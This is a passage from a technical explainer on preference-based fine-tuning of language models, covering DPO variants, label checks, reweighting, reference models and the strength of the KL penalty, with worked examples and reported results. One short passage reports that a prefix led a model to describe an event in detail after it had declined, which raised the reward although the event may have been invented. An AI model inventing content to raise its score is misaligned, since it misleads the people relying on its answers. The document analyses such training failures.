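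In the second and third rows, training makes the policy worse than the reference model, even though all the labels are correct. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens when comparisons between the first and third responses make up more than about 65 per cent of the data. RLHF with the true rewards would reach probabilities of about 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25 in the same one-parameter family, with an average reward of 2.42. RLHF maximises the reward of the policy's own responses, so the number of comparisons does not affect the result once the reward model is accurate.

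A language model has billions of parameters, so it is uncertain how often such a stark trade-off arises. But the way developers build preference datasets does make comparisons uneven. OffSeeker's dataset, for example, pairs only the best attempts with the worst, so it never compares two good attempts. When responses come from several models, it helps to count how often each model's responses are compared with those of every other model. If most pairs contrast a mediocre response with a poor one, developers can address this directly by adding comparisons between mediocre and excellent responses.

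### Adding auxiliary variables to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues' own remedy, AuxDPO, changes the loss instead. It rests on an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference model. In that region, the effect of a reward function on RLHF depends only on the sum

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

averaged over prompts. Reward functions that differ in other respects lead RLHF to the same policy. In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, $-1$ and 0, so only the difference between the first two rewards matters.

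AuxDPO gives each training response its own adjustable number $\delta$, which it adds to the implicit reward when fitting the labels. A penalty keeps the sum above close to zero when $\delta$ replaces the reward. The $\delta$ values can therefore account for preferences that the policy cannot express, without changing the direction in which RLHF would move the policy. They are not used when the trained policy generates text.

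In the example, the penalty requires the first two responses to have the same $\delta$. Implicit rewards of $-0.5$, 0.5 and 0, plus auxiliary values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, give totals of 1, 2 and 0. These totals differ from each other by the same amounts as the true rewards do, so they fit every comparison exactly. The solution is the same whether 90 per cent or a third of the comparisons are between the first and third responses.

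At $\beta=1$ the resulting policy gives the best response a probability of 0.507. This improves on the reference model but falls short of RLHF's 0.66, because the approximation is poor when $\beta$ is this small. AuxDPO also needs comparisons that connect all three responses. If only the first and third are compared, $\delta$ can fit the labels for any value of $\theta$, so the data do not determine the policy.

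Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO, 31.7 after IPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. When they trained on other MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 and AuxDPO 52.0. They also measured how well three models ranked the responses in RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 8 per cent relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent. AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison in this set, though IPO did better than both when Llama-3.2-1B ranked MMLU-Pro answers.

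AuxDPO's gains were largest when the test data differed from the training data, so it is worth trying under distribution shift. The main comparisons don't include RLHF or vary how often each pair appears, so they don't establish that correcting the projection caused the improvement.

### A label check by source

A few hundred human judgements can show whether a judge's labels hold for the responses in question. The developer samples pairs from the reference model, using prompts from the training set, and draws separate random samples of external and mixed pairs. A mixed pair contains one response from the reference model and one from elsewhere. Trusted annotators label all the pairs, with the responses in random order and their sources hidden. The judge labels the same pairs, and the developer calculates how often it agrees with the annotators in each group.

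If the agreement rate is $p$ over $n$ pairs, its 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 400 pairs and 70 per cent agreement, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 65.5 and 74.5 per cent. With 100 pairs, the margin doubles to 9 points. The margin is also wider when comparing two groups. If agreement is 80 per cent on 400 external pairs and 70 per cent on 400 reference-sampled pairs, the difference is 10 points with a margin of 6. With 100 pairs in each group, the margin would be 12 points, too wide to rule out equal reliability. At three minutes per pair, one annotator would need 60 hours to label three groups of 400.

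Annotators make mistakes too, so a second person should label part of each group. Suppose two annotators agree on 75 per cent of pairs. If their errors are independent and equally common, each is right about 85 per cent of the time. A judge that agrees with them on 70 per cent of pairs is then right about 78 per cent of the time, because some of the disagreements are the annotators' mistakes. A lower agreement rate on reference-sampled pairs may mean that two samples from one model are hard to tell apart, in which case the annotators will also agree less with each other.

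In mixed pairs, the direction of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge and the annotators agree on 320 of 400 mixed pairs, or 80 per cent. If the judge prefers the external response in 76 of the 80 disagreements, it is strongly biased towards that source. Errors without such a bias do less harm. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a response that truly wins 90 per cent of comparisons appears to win 74 per cent. The difference in implicit reward that DPO learns shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but the better response still has the higher reward.

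Relabelling makes sense when the responses are useful and the annotators agree with each other, but the judge is clearly less reliable on one source or biased between sources. The developer can try a different judge, or one retrained with examples from that source. The new judge needs to be checked against a fresh sample of human labels, because picking the best of several judges on the same 400 pairs overstates the chosen judge's accuracy.

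If the labels are correct but source or style predicts them, relabelling the same pairs will not help. The dataset then needs rebalancing with more pairs whose responses come from the same source, more pairs in which the usually preferred source or style loses, or more comparisons between good responses. Collecting such pairs is better than reversing correct labels to balance the dataset.

A developer might discard a pair when annotators cannot agree on a winner, when the judge's two scores are almost equal, or when the judge does no better than chance on that kind of response and human labels would cost too much. The developer should first check which responses would disappear from the data. If the discarded pairs would include nearly all the examples of a kind of response that the reference model often gives, paying annotators to label some of them is safer than training without any.

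## Bringing the reference model and the data closer together

Even when the labels are reliable, the training responses may be very different from what the reference model would write. A developer can move the reference model towards the data by fine-tuning it, or move the data towards the reference model by replacing or blending responses. Reweighting leaves the reference model and the responses unchanged, but gives more influence to pairs that the policy might have produced itself. A developer can also compare the policy with a different reference model, or use no reference model at all.

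### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses

The developer first fine-tunes the starting model on the chosen responses alone, usually for one pass through the data. The fine-tuned model is then both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO, as in Rafailov and colleagues' original dialogue experiment. Fine-tuning helps because a response's probability under DPO's optimal policy includes its reference probability as a multiplicative factor. If a good response from an external source has a tiny reference probability, that probability must increase greatly before the policy is likely to produce the response, and fine-tuning provides much of the increase.

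In the A/B/C example, annotators prefer B to A 60 per cent of the time, so the chosen responses are 60 per cent B and 40 per cent A. Suppose the developer stops fine-tuning when the model is halfway between its original probabilities and these proportions. The table shows the result of DPO at $\beta=0.1$, using the same softmax model as before.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference model | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
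| After DPO from the original | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned reference model | 0.650 | 0.305 | 0.045 |
| After DPO from the fine-tuned model | 0.035 | 0.947 | 0.018 |

After fine-tuning, B starts at about 30 per cent and takes nearly everything, so C no longer gains from DPO.

The example also shows the drawbacks. C lost half its probability during fine-tuning only because the data do not contain it, and longer fine-tuning would have removed it almost entirely. B ends at 95 per cent, although annotators only slightly prefer it, because fine-tuning and DPO use the same labels. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it now measures the distance from the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

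Fine-tuning also copies whatever else the chosen responses have in common, including their style and mistakes. In the experiments in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the effect of fine-tuning varied widely with the choice of responses. One pass over the chosen responses in Magpie-Air, a dataset of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.1 to 23.0, while one pass over UltraFeedback's chosen responses instead lowered it to 9.8. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score, the other starting model's, fell from about 27 to 25.3 with Magpie-Air and to 13.4 with UltraFeedback.

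### Six combinations of fine-tuning and data source

The researchers then trained both models with DPO in six settings, using three kinds of pairs, each with and without first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The pairs came from the dataset, from two random samples generated by the model, or from the best and worst of six samples it generated. The table shows the average score of the trained models' responses from the reward model ArmoRM, multiplied by 1,000.

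| Training | Tülu, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151.9 | 159.8 | 129.3 | 134.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 164.9 | 163.3 | 121.9 | 125.8 |
| DPO, external pairs | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| DPO, own random pairs | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
| DPO, own best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then external pairs | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
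| Fine-tuning, then own random pairs | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then own best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |

(The paper's detailed results give 190.4 instead of 194.3 for Tülu with fine-tuning and external pairs.)

On Magpie-Air, fine-tuning first improved the result in all six comparisons. But the largest gain, 14 points, came with Tülu's own best and worst samples, which had little mismatch to reduce, so much of the benefit probably came from learning better answers from a stronger model. Mistral's results on UltraFeedback are better evidence that reducing the mismatch helps. Fine-tuning made Mistral worse, but its score after DPO on external pairs was 141.7, compared with 138.1 without fine-tuning. In the other five comparisons on UltraFeedback, fine-tuning first lowered the final score, though in two of them by only 0.4.

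Replacing the external responses with the model's own improved the results on UltraFeedback, but lowered Tülu's scores by 10 to 14 points on Magpie-Air, where the external answers were better than its own. The UltraFeedback comparison also favours the model's own samples, because ArmoRM both labelled them and scored the trained models, whereas GPT-4 labelled the external pairs. Replacement also takes a lot of compute, since six responses to each of UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts make about 367,000 responses to generate and score.

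Developers often pair the best and worst of several samples to get a clear contrast. The paper reports that DPO did better with random pairs "in multiple cases". In the scores above, random pairs did better only with Tülu on Magpie-Air, and the difference was negligible after fine-tuning. After a correction for response length, random pairs won all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and lost all four on UltraFeedback. A random pair needs only two samples per prompt, so it takes less compute to try first. The researchers trained each configuration once and reported the best of nine hyperparameter settings, so differences of a point or less mean little.

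### Blending own and external text

Replacing all the external responses discards good answers that the model cannot write itself. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, kept some of them by sampling five responses per prompt from the model and adding one from GPT-4-turbo, which also scored the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the resulting pairs, compared with 28.2 after DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The judge and the external model also changed, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from mixing the two sources of responses.

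Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, combined the two sources within a single response. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model to be trained wrote the rest. They collected five such responses per prompt and paired the two that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. They also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6, which makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often.

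The method limits the mismatch to the opening tokens. Let $p$ be the external prefix and $s$ the model's continuation. If we ignore the change in temperature, the density ratio for the whole response is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(p\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,p)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p\mid x)}.$$

With a difference of 0.4 nats per token, the ratio is $e^{3.2}\approx25$ for an eight-token prefix and $e^{80}$ for a 200-token external response.

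The following results are for Gemma-2-9B-it with UltraFeedback prompts. Consistency measures, per token, how closely a response matches the model's own output, and is near 1 for the model's own samples. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. For the last row, the model rewrote the stronger model's complete answers in its own words.

| Training responses | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
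|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| External prefix, own continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| External answer, rewritten | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

A few external tokens brought most of the improvement in reward with almost no loss of consistency. Beyond about ten tokens, the reward rose only slightly while consistency kept falling, and beyond 50 tokens the reward fell too. The benefit was similar but smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 50.6 when trained on external prefixes it had continued itself, 48.1 with its own samples and 46.9 with external responses. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and prefix lengths for their method but used published settings for the model's own samples.

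If both responses in a pair begin with the same prefix, the prefix's log-probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, so the policy doesn't learn to open its answers that way. A prefix can also lead the model to give an answer it would otherwise have avoided for good reason. In one example, the model declined to describe a specific event without the prefix, but described one in detail when its answer began with "A few years ago". The reward rose, although the model may have invented the event.

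### Reweighting the existing pairs

Reweighting requires no new responses. Zhou and colleagues start from an imaginary procedure, in which a developer samples pairs from the current policy and keeps only those that already have a label in the dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities under the policy. Their method, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), imitates this by weighting the DPO loss on each pair:

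$$\mathcal L_{\text{WPO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The probabilities of whole responses are too small and variable to serve as weights, so WPO uses an average per token:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, and dividing by it keeps the weights comparable between prompts where the model is confident and prompts where it is unsure. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot reduce its loss by shrinking them. The consistency scores in the table above use the same formula. A pair of Gemma's own responses would get a weight of $0.91^2\approx0.83$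 and an external pair would get $0.54^2\approx0.29$, so the external pair would have about a third as much influence.

With UltraFeedback's external pairs, WPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores over DPO from 28.2 to 33.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6 to 24.4 for a supervised Mistral-7B model. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response achieved nearly the full gain, but weighting them only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. Having rejected responses that resemble the policy's own therefore seems to matter most. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap with training on the policy's own samples.

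WPO can also reduce performance. With blended data, Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 66.7 per cent after WPO, compared with 75.1 after DPO. Wang and colleagues later tested WPO on a similar blend, with four of the model's own samples and one complete response from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct per prompt. Llama scored 16.4 on Arena-Hard, below both its starting score of 21.2 and the 35.2 it reached with DPO on its own samples. Gemma, however, scored 59.8, compared with 56.8 for DPO on its own samples. With continued prefixes instead of complete external responses, Llama scored 26.7 after WPO and 37.9 after DPO.

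### Importance weights and their variance

Importance sampling is the standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. For any function $f$ of a response,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}f(y)\right]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)],$$

provided that the reference model gives some probability to every response the policy can produce. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* applies this to both responses in a pair and caps the result at a value $\epsilon$:

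$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right).$$

(The paper's formula uses a maximum, but its text describes an upper cap.) Multiplying the DPO loss by the uncapped weight would give an unbiased estimate of the loss on the current policy's own responses.

The method assumes that the reference model generated the pairs, so it corrects for policy drift but not for the initial mismatch. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 1, whatever its source. In the A/B/C example, half the external responses are A and half are B, so the correct starting weight for an A–B pair would be $(0.9\times0.01)/(0.5\times0.5)=0.036$. Calculating this weight requires the source's probabilities, which developers often do not have.

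Even with the right source, the weights vary enormously for long responses, because each one is a product over hundreds of tokens. Suppose the log-ratio of policy to reference probability varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 nats. For a pair of 200-token responses, the variance of the total log-ratio is $400\times0.1^2=4$. The weights are then approximately log-normal, and $n$ weighted pairs carry as much information as $n\,e^{-4}$ unweighted ones, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs is equivalent to about 180 unweighted pairs. If the standard deviation per token is 0.2, the variance is 16 and the dataset is equivalent to less than one unweighted pair.

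Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biased. In the first case, a cap of $\epsilon=e\approx2.7$ raises the effective size of the dataset from 180 to about 2,900 pairs, but it removes about half the total weight, all of it from the 7 per cent of pairs that the current policy favours most. The capped loss therefore gives too little weight to the pairs that best represent the policy. WPO's per-token averages also reduce the variance, but they do not estimate the loss under the policy's distribution either.

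In the summarisation experiment, a cap of $e$ gave the highest win rate, about 92 per cent. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Anthropic dialogue data, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO. With UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.3 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for DPO and 6.9 per cent for Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, so the theory does not explain the improvement over DPO. Neither importance weights nor WPO can provide evidence about C, because a weight only changes the influence of pairs already in the data.

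### Using another reference model, or none

The reference model can differ from the checkpoint where training starts. If it is a stronger model, the policy learns from that model's probabilities as well as from the labels. Suppose a stronger reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. With a 60 per cent preference for B over A and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference ratio of B to A by 58. The final ratio is about 64 to 1, compared with 0.64 to 1 with the original reference model.

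But large differences between the models can outweigh the labels. Suppose the stronger model favours one response in a pair over the other by 80 nats more than the starting policy does, which takes only 0.4 nats per token over 200 tokens. At $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards then start 8 apart. If the stronger model favours the chosen response, the loss starts at about 8 and the pair gets almost the maximum weight. If it favours the rejected response, the loss starts at 0.0003 and the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a stronger reference model helps only if it is compatible with the policy, which is consistent with this calculation.

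SimPO, a method from 2024, removes the reference model altogether. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

This saves the memory and computation for a second network, but the mismatch between the policy and the data remains. For example, a chosen response from a stronger model might have an average log-probability of $-1.2$, and a rejected response from the policy itself an average of $-0.8$. At $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the SimPO loss on this pair starts at 1.54, whereas the DPO loss always starts at 0.693. SimPO keeps pushing until the external response is more probable per token than the rejected one, while DPO only compares each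 response with its own starting probability.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* included SimPO in its six settings. When Tülu trained on Magpie-Air's external pairs without fine-tuning first, the best SimPO checkpoint was the model before any SimPO training. When Tülu was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, SimPO reached a length-corrected reward of 197.5 on the same scale as above, compared with 190.4 for DPO. With the best setting for each method, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four combinations of model and dataset and tied in the fourth. But on a set of programming problems, SimPO passed 22.3 per cent of test cases, far fewer than DPO's 30.2 per cent and slightly more than the starting model's 20.9 per cent.

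### An order for trying the remedies

The steps below are listed roughly in order of the resources they need, starting with the fewest. After each step, the developer should compare the result with plain DPO on held-out prompts, using a judge that did not label the training data.

1. **Reweight the pairs.** WPO adds little computation, since training already produces the token probabilities. It makes most sense when only some of the pairs lie far from the reference model, because giving every pair the same low weight would not change their relative influence. SimPO is also cheap to try on chat data, preferably after fine-tuning on good responses.
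2. **Try a related reference model.** This takes one scoring pass over the data. It is worth doing if the developer has a stronger model from the same family whose probabilities for the training responses are close to the policy's.
3. **Fine-tune on the chosen responses.** This adds a training run. A blind comparison of a few hundred chosen responses with the model's own should come first, because fine-tuning on worse answers can halve the model's score.
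4. **Sample and label the model's own pairs.** Two responses per prompt are enough for a first trial. More samples allow a wider contrast but do not reliably improve the result.
5. **Blend in a stronger model's text.** Continuing short prefixes needs both models and a judge, so it suits cases where the model's own samples are too weak and complete external answers are too far from its distribution.

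Sampling again as the policy changes takes more work than any of these, because the developer has to repeat the generation and labelling in every round.

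## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

For a given set of pairs and reference model, $\beta$ determines how far a given preference moves the policy. The right value depends on how rare the better responses are under the reference model, so a value that works for pairs sampled from the reference model may be too large for external pairs.

### How beta weighs the labels against the reference model

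The formula for DPO's optimal policy from Pan and colleagues shows this dependence. They prove it with a functional derivative, but looking at two responses at a time gives the same result. Suppose the chosen responses are independent draws from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_l$. For two particular responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt, a pair in which $a$ beats $b$ has probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and a pair in which $b$ beats $a$ has probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the one in the data, which requires

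$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

An implicit reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ for every response meets this condition for all pairs at once. The implicit reward is also $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant, so solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

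Pan and colleagues show that the same policy minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy moves towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds it back.

In the A/B/C example, suppose B makes up 80 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, and A makes up the rest. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then 4 for B and 1/4 for A, so the data favour B by a factor of 16. The reference model favours A by 90 to 1, so the optimal odds of B against A are $16^{1/\beta}/90$. The table gives B's share of the combined probability of A and B, with a second column for a reference model that assigns them equal probability.

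| $\beta$ | B's share, reference odds 90 to 1 against | B's share, equal reference odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

B overtakes A when $16^{1/\beta}=90$, at $\beta=\ln16/\ln90\approx0.62$. The formula gives no value for C, which appears among neither the chosen nor the rejected responses.

In general, the crossover lies at the difference in reward divided by the log of the reference odds. For whole texts that value can be very small. If the reference model gives an external response a log-probability 80 nats below that of its own answer, a reward difference of $\ln16\approx2.77$ overcomes the gap only when $\beta$ is below 0.035. (A policy does not have to reproduce the external text word for word, so it may learn much of the content at a larger $\beta$.)

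A smaller $\beta$ also magnifies reward errors. An error of 0.2 in the reward difference multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is 1.2 at $\beta=1$, 7.4 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 300 at $\beta=0.035$. This is one reason to fine-tune on good external responses before lowering $\beta$. With the fine-tuned reference model from the previous section, which gives A 65 per cent and B 30.5 per cent, B's share would already be 88 per cent at $\beta=1$.

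These numbers assume that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Under that assumption, 32 per cent of the pairs would compare a response with itself, and B would win 94 per cent of the comparisons with A. If every pair instead contrasts A with B and B wins 80 per cent of the time, the chosen and rejected shares stay the same, but the data favour B by a factor of only 4. Getting the same results then requires halving every value of $\beta$ in the table, and the crossover falls to 0.31. Developers usually pair different responses, so the formula tends to overstate how far DPO will move the model.

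### When one response always wins

If B never appears among the rejected responses, $\pi_l(\text{B})$ is zero and the density ratio is infinite. The optimum then gives A no probability relative to B, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss on an A–B pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $h$ is the increase in the log-odds of B over A. This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so only early stopping limits the policy.

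In this situation, $\beta$ affects how far the policy moves before the gradient fades. When the predicted win rate reaches 99 per cent, the weight on the pair has dropped to a fiftieth of its starting value, and $h$ is $\log(99)/\beta$, which is 46 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 460 nats at $\beta=0.01$.

The problem is common because most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with one label, so the chosen response has won every recorded comparison. Labels for other prompts constrain the policy through the shared parameters, but repeated passes over the data weaken this constraint.

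Azar and colleagues identified this weakness in 2023, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, and proposed IPO in response. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that gives the log-odds a finite target:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\ell_w-\ell_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios of policy to reference probability for the chosen and the rejected response.

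If B wins with probability $p$, the IPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of B over A have risen by $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, that is 5 nats when B always wins, which gives B 62 per cent of the combined probability of A and B. When B wins 60 per cent of the time, the increase is 1 nat under IPO and 4.05 under DPO, so IPO also changes the policy less when labels are noisy. A developer who switches between the two losses has to tune $\beta$ again.

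IPO limits how far the policy moves on the training pairs but not elsewhere, so it needs global coverage, as DPO does. Song and colleagues proved this requirement.

### Why the measured KL can grow anyway

DPO has the same limitation for any $\beta$. Its loss covers only the training responses, so the policy can drift without penalty towards texts that appear in no pair, as it did with C.

In 2024, Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models with DPO for one epoch on the Reddit summarisation data, then sampled summaries from them to measure their KL divergence from the reference model. It was 45 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger model had diverged by at least 1.3 nats per token.

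A developer therefore can't infer the actual divergence from $\beta$ and has to measure it, which takes new samples but no labels.

### What sweeps over beta have found

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy keeps improving on its training measure while the quality of its responses falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods. Quality deteriorated across a wide range of KL values, often before the end of the first epoch. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that DPO was sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty.

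Huang and colleagues later varied $\beta$ and the length of training together. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare its output with a baseline. The table gives DPO's win rates, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

With $\beta$ at the usual 0.05, quality peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then declined. At 0.005, one epoch ruined the model. The number of epochs matters as much as $\beta$, so anyone who compares only final checkpoints in a sweep may reject a value that worked well earlier in the run.

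Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and two values of $\beta$ on one task are too few to identify the best one. The training data and the reference model were somewhat mismatched from the start, because the summaries in this dataset came from models other than Pythia. But the experiments did not compare these summaries with pairs sampled from the reference model, so the prediction that rare external responses need a smaller $\beta$ is supported only by the formula.

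### Beta in length-normalised losses

Published values of $\beta$ differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because they belong to different losses. The 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used $\beta=5$, fifty times DPO's original default, in a loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,\ell_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\beta\,\ell_l}{|y_l|}\right),$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the same log-ratios as in the IPO loss.

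For a pair of 200-token responses, $\beta=5$ has the same effect as $5/200=0.025$ in the standard loss. The equivalent is 0.1 for 50-token responses and 0.005 for 1,000-token responses. The seemingly strict $\beta=5$ is therefore looser than the standard default for all but short answers.

If the two responses differ in length, no single $\beta$ in the standard loss is equivalent to a given $\beta$ in the length-normalised loss, which divides $\beta$ by the length of each response. With a normalised $\beta$ of 5, the coefficient is 0.0125 for a chosen response of 400 tokens and 0.05 for a rejected response of 100, so a change of 1 nat in the rejected response's log-probability counts as much as 4 nats in the chosen one's. Multiplying a standard $\beta$ by the average response length gives a reasonable starting point for the normalised loss, but the developer still has to tune it.

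SimPO's $\beta$ is different again, because without a reference model it only scales the log-probabilities and does not penalise divergence from anything.

### Penalising the policy's own responses

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) restores the part of the penalty that DPO leaves out. Their analysis suggests an ideal procedure, which would discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$, the limit that bounded rewards impose on RLHF, and then minimise the DPO loss over the rest. DPO would then have the same guarantee as RLHF, which needs coverage only within a KL ball. Nobody can search the policies this way, so HyPO adds the divergence to the loss with a separate weight $\lambda$:

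$$\mathcal L_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step uses a batch of labelled pairs for the first term and a batch of new, unlabelled responses from the current policy for the second. The gradient of the second term is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

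because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero. A sampled response that has become much more likely than under the reference model therefore loses probability, even if it resembles nothing in the dataset.

In the earlier A/B/C case where annotators preferred B 60 per cent of the time, the DPO loss had the same minimum whatever probability C received. Even a very small $\lambda$ breaks the tie in favour of the policy with the lowest divergence, which gives A 47 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 23 per cent. In the softmax model, DPO alone took C to 32 per cent. HyPO rules out the extreme solutions, but C still ends well above its original 9 per cent. Bringing C closer to that figure requires a $\lambda$ large enough to limit B's probability too.

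In Song and colleagues' 2024 summarisation experiments, HyPO gave the larger Pythia model a lower KL divergence than DPO did (49 nats against 69) and a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 (50.5 per cent against 44.4). For the smaller model, the divergence was 27 nats against 45, and the win rate was 46.4 per cent against 42.2. HyPO also kept the divergence lower when training ran for five epochs.

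They then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Averages over five knowledge and reasoning tests hardly differed.

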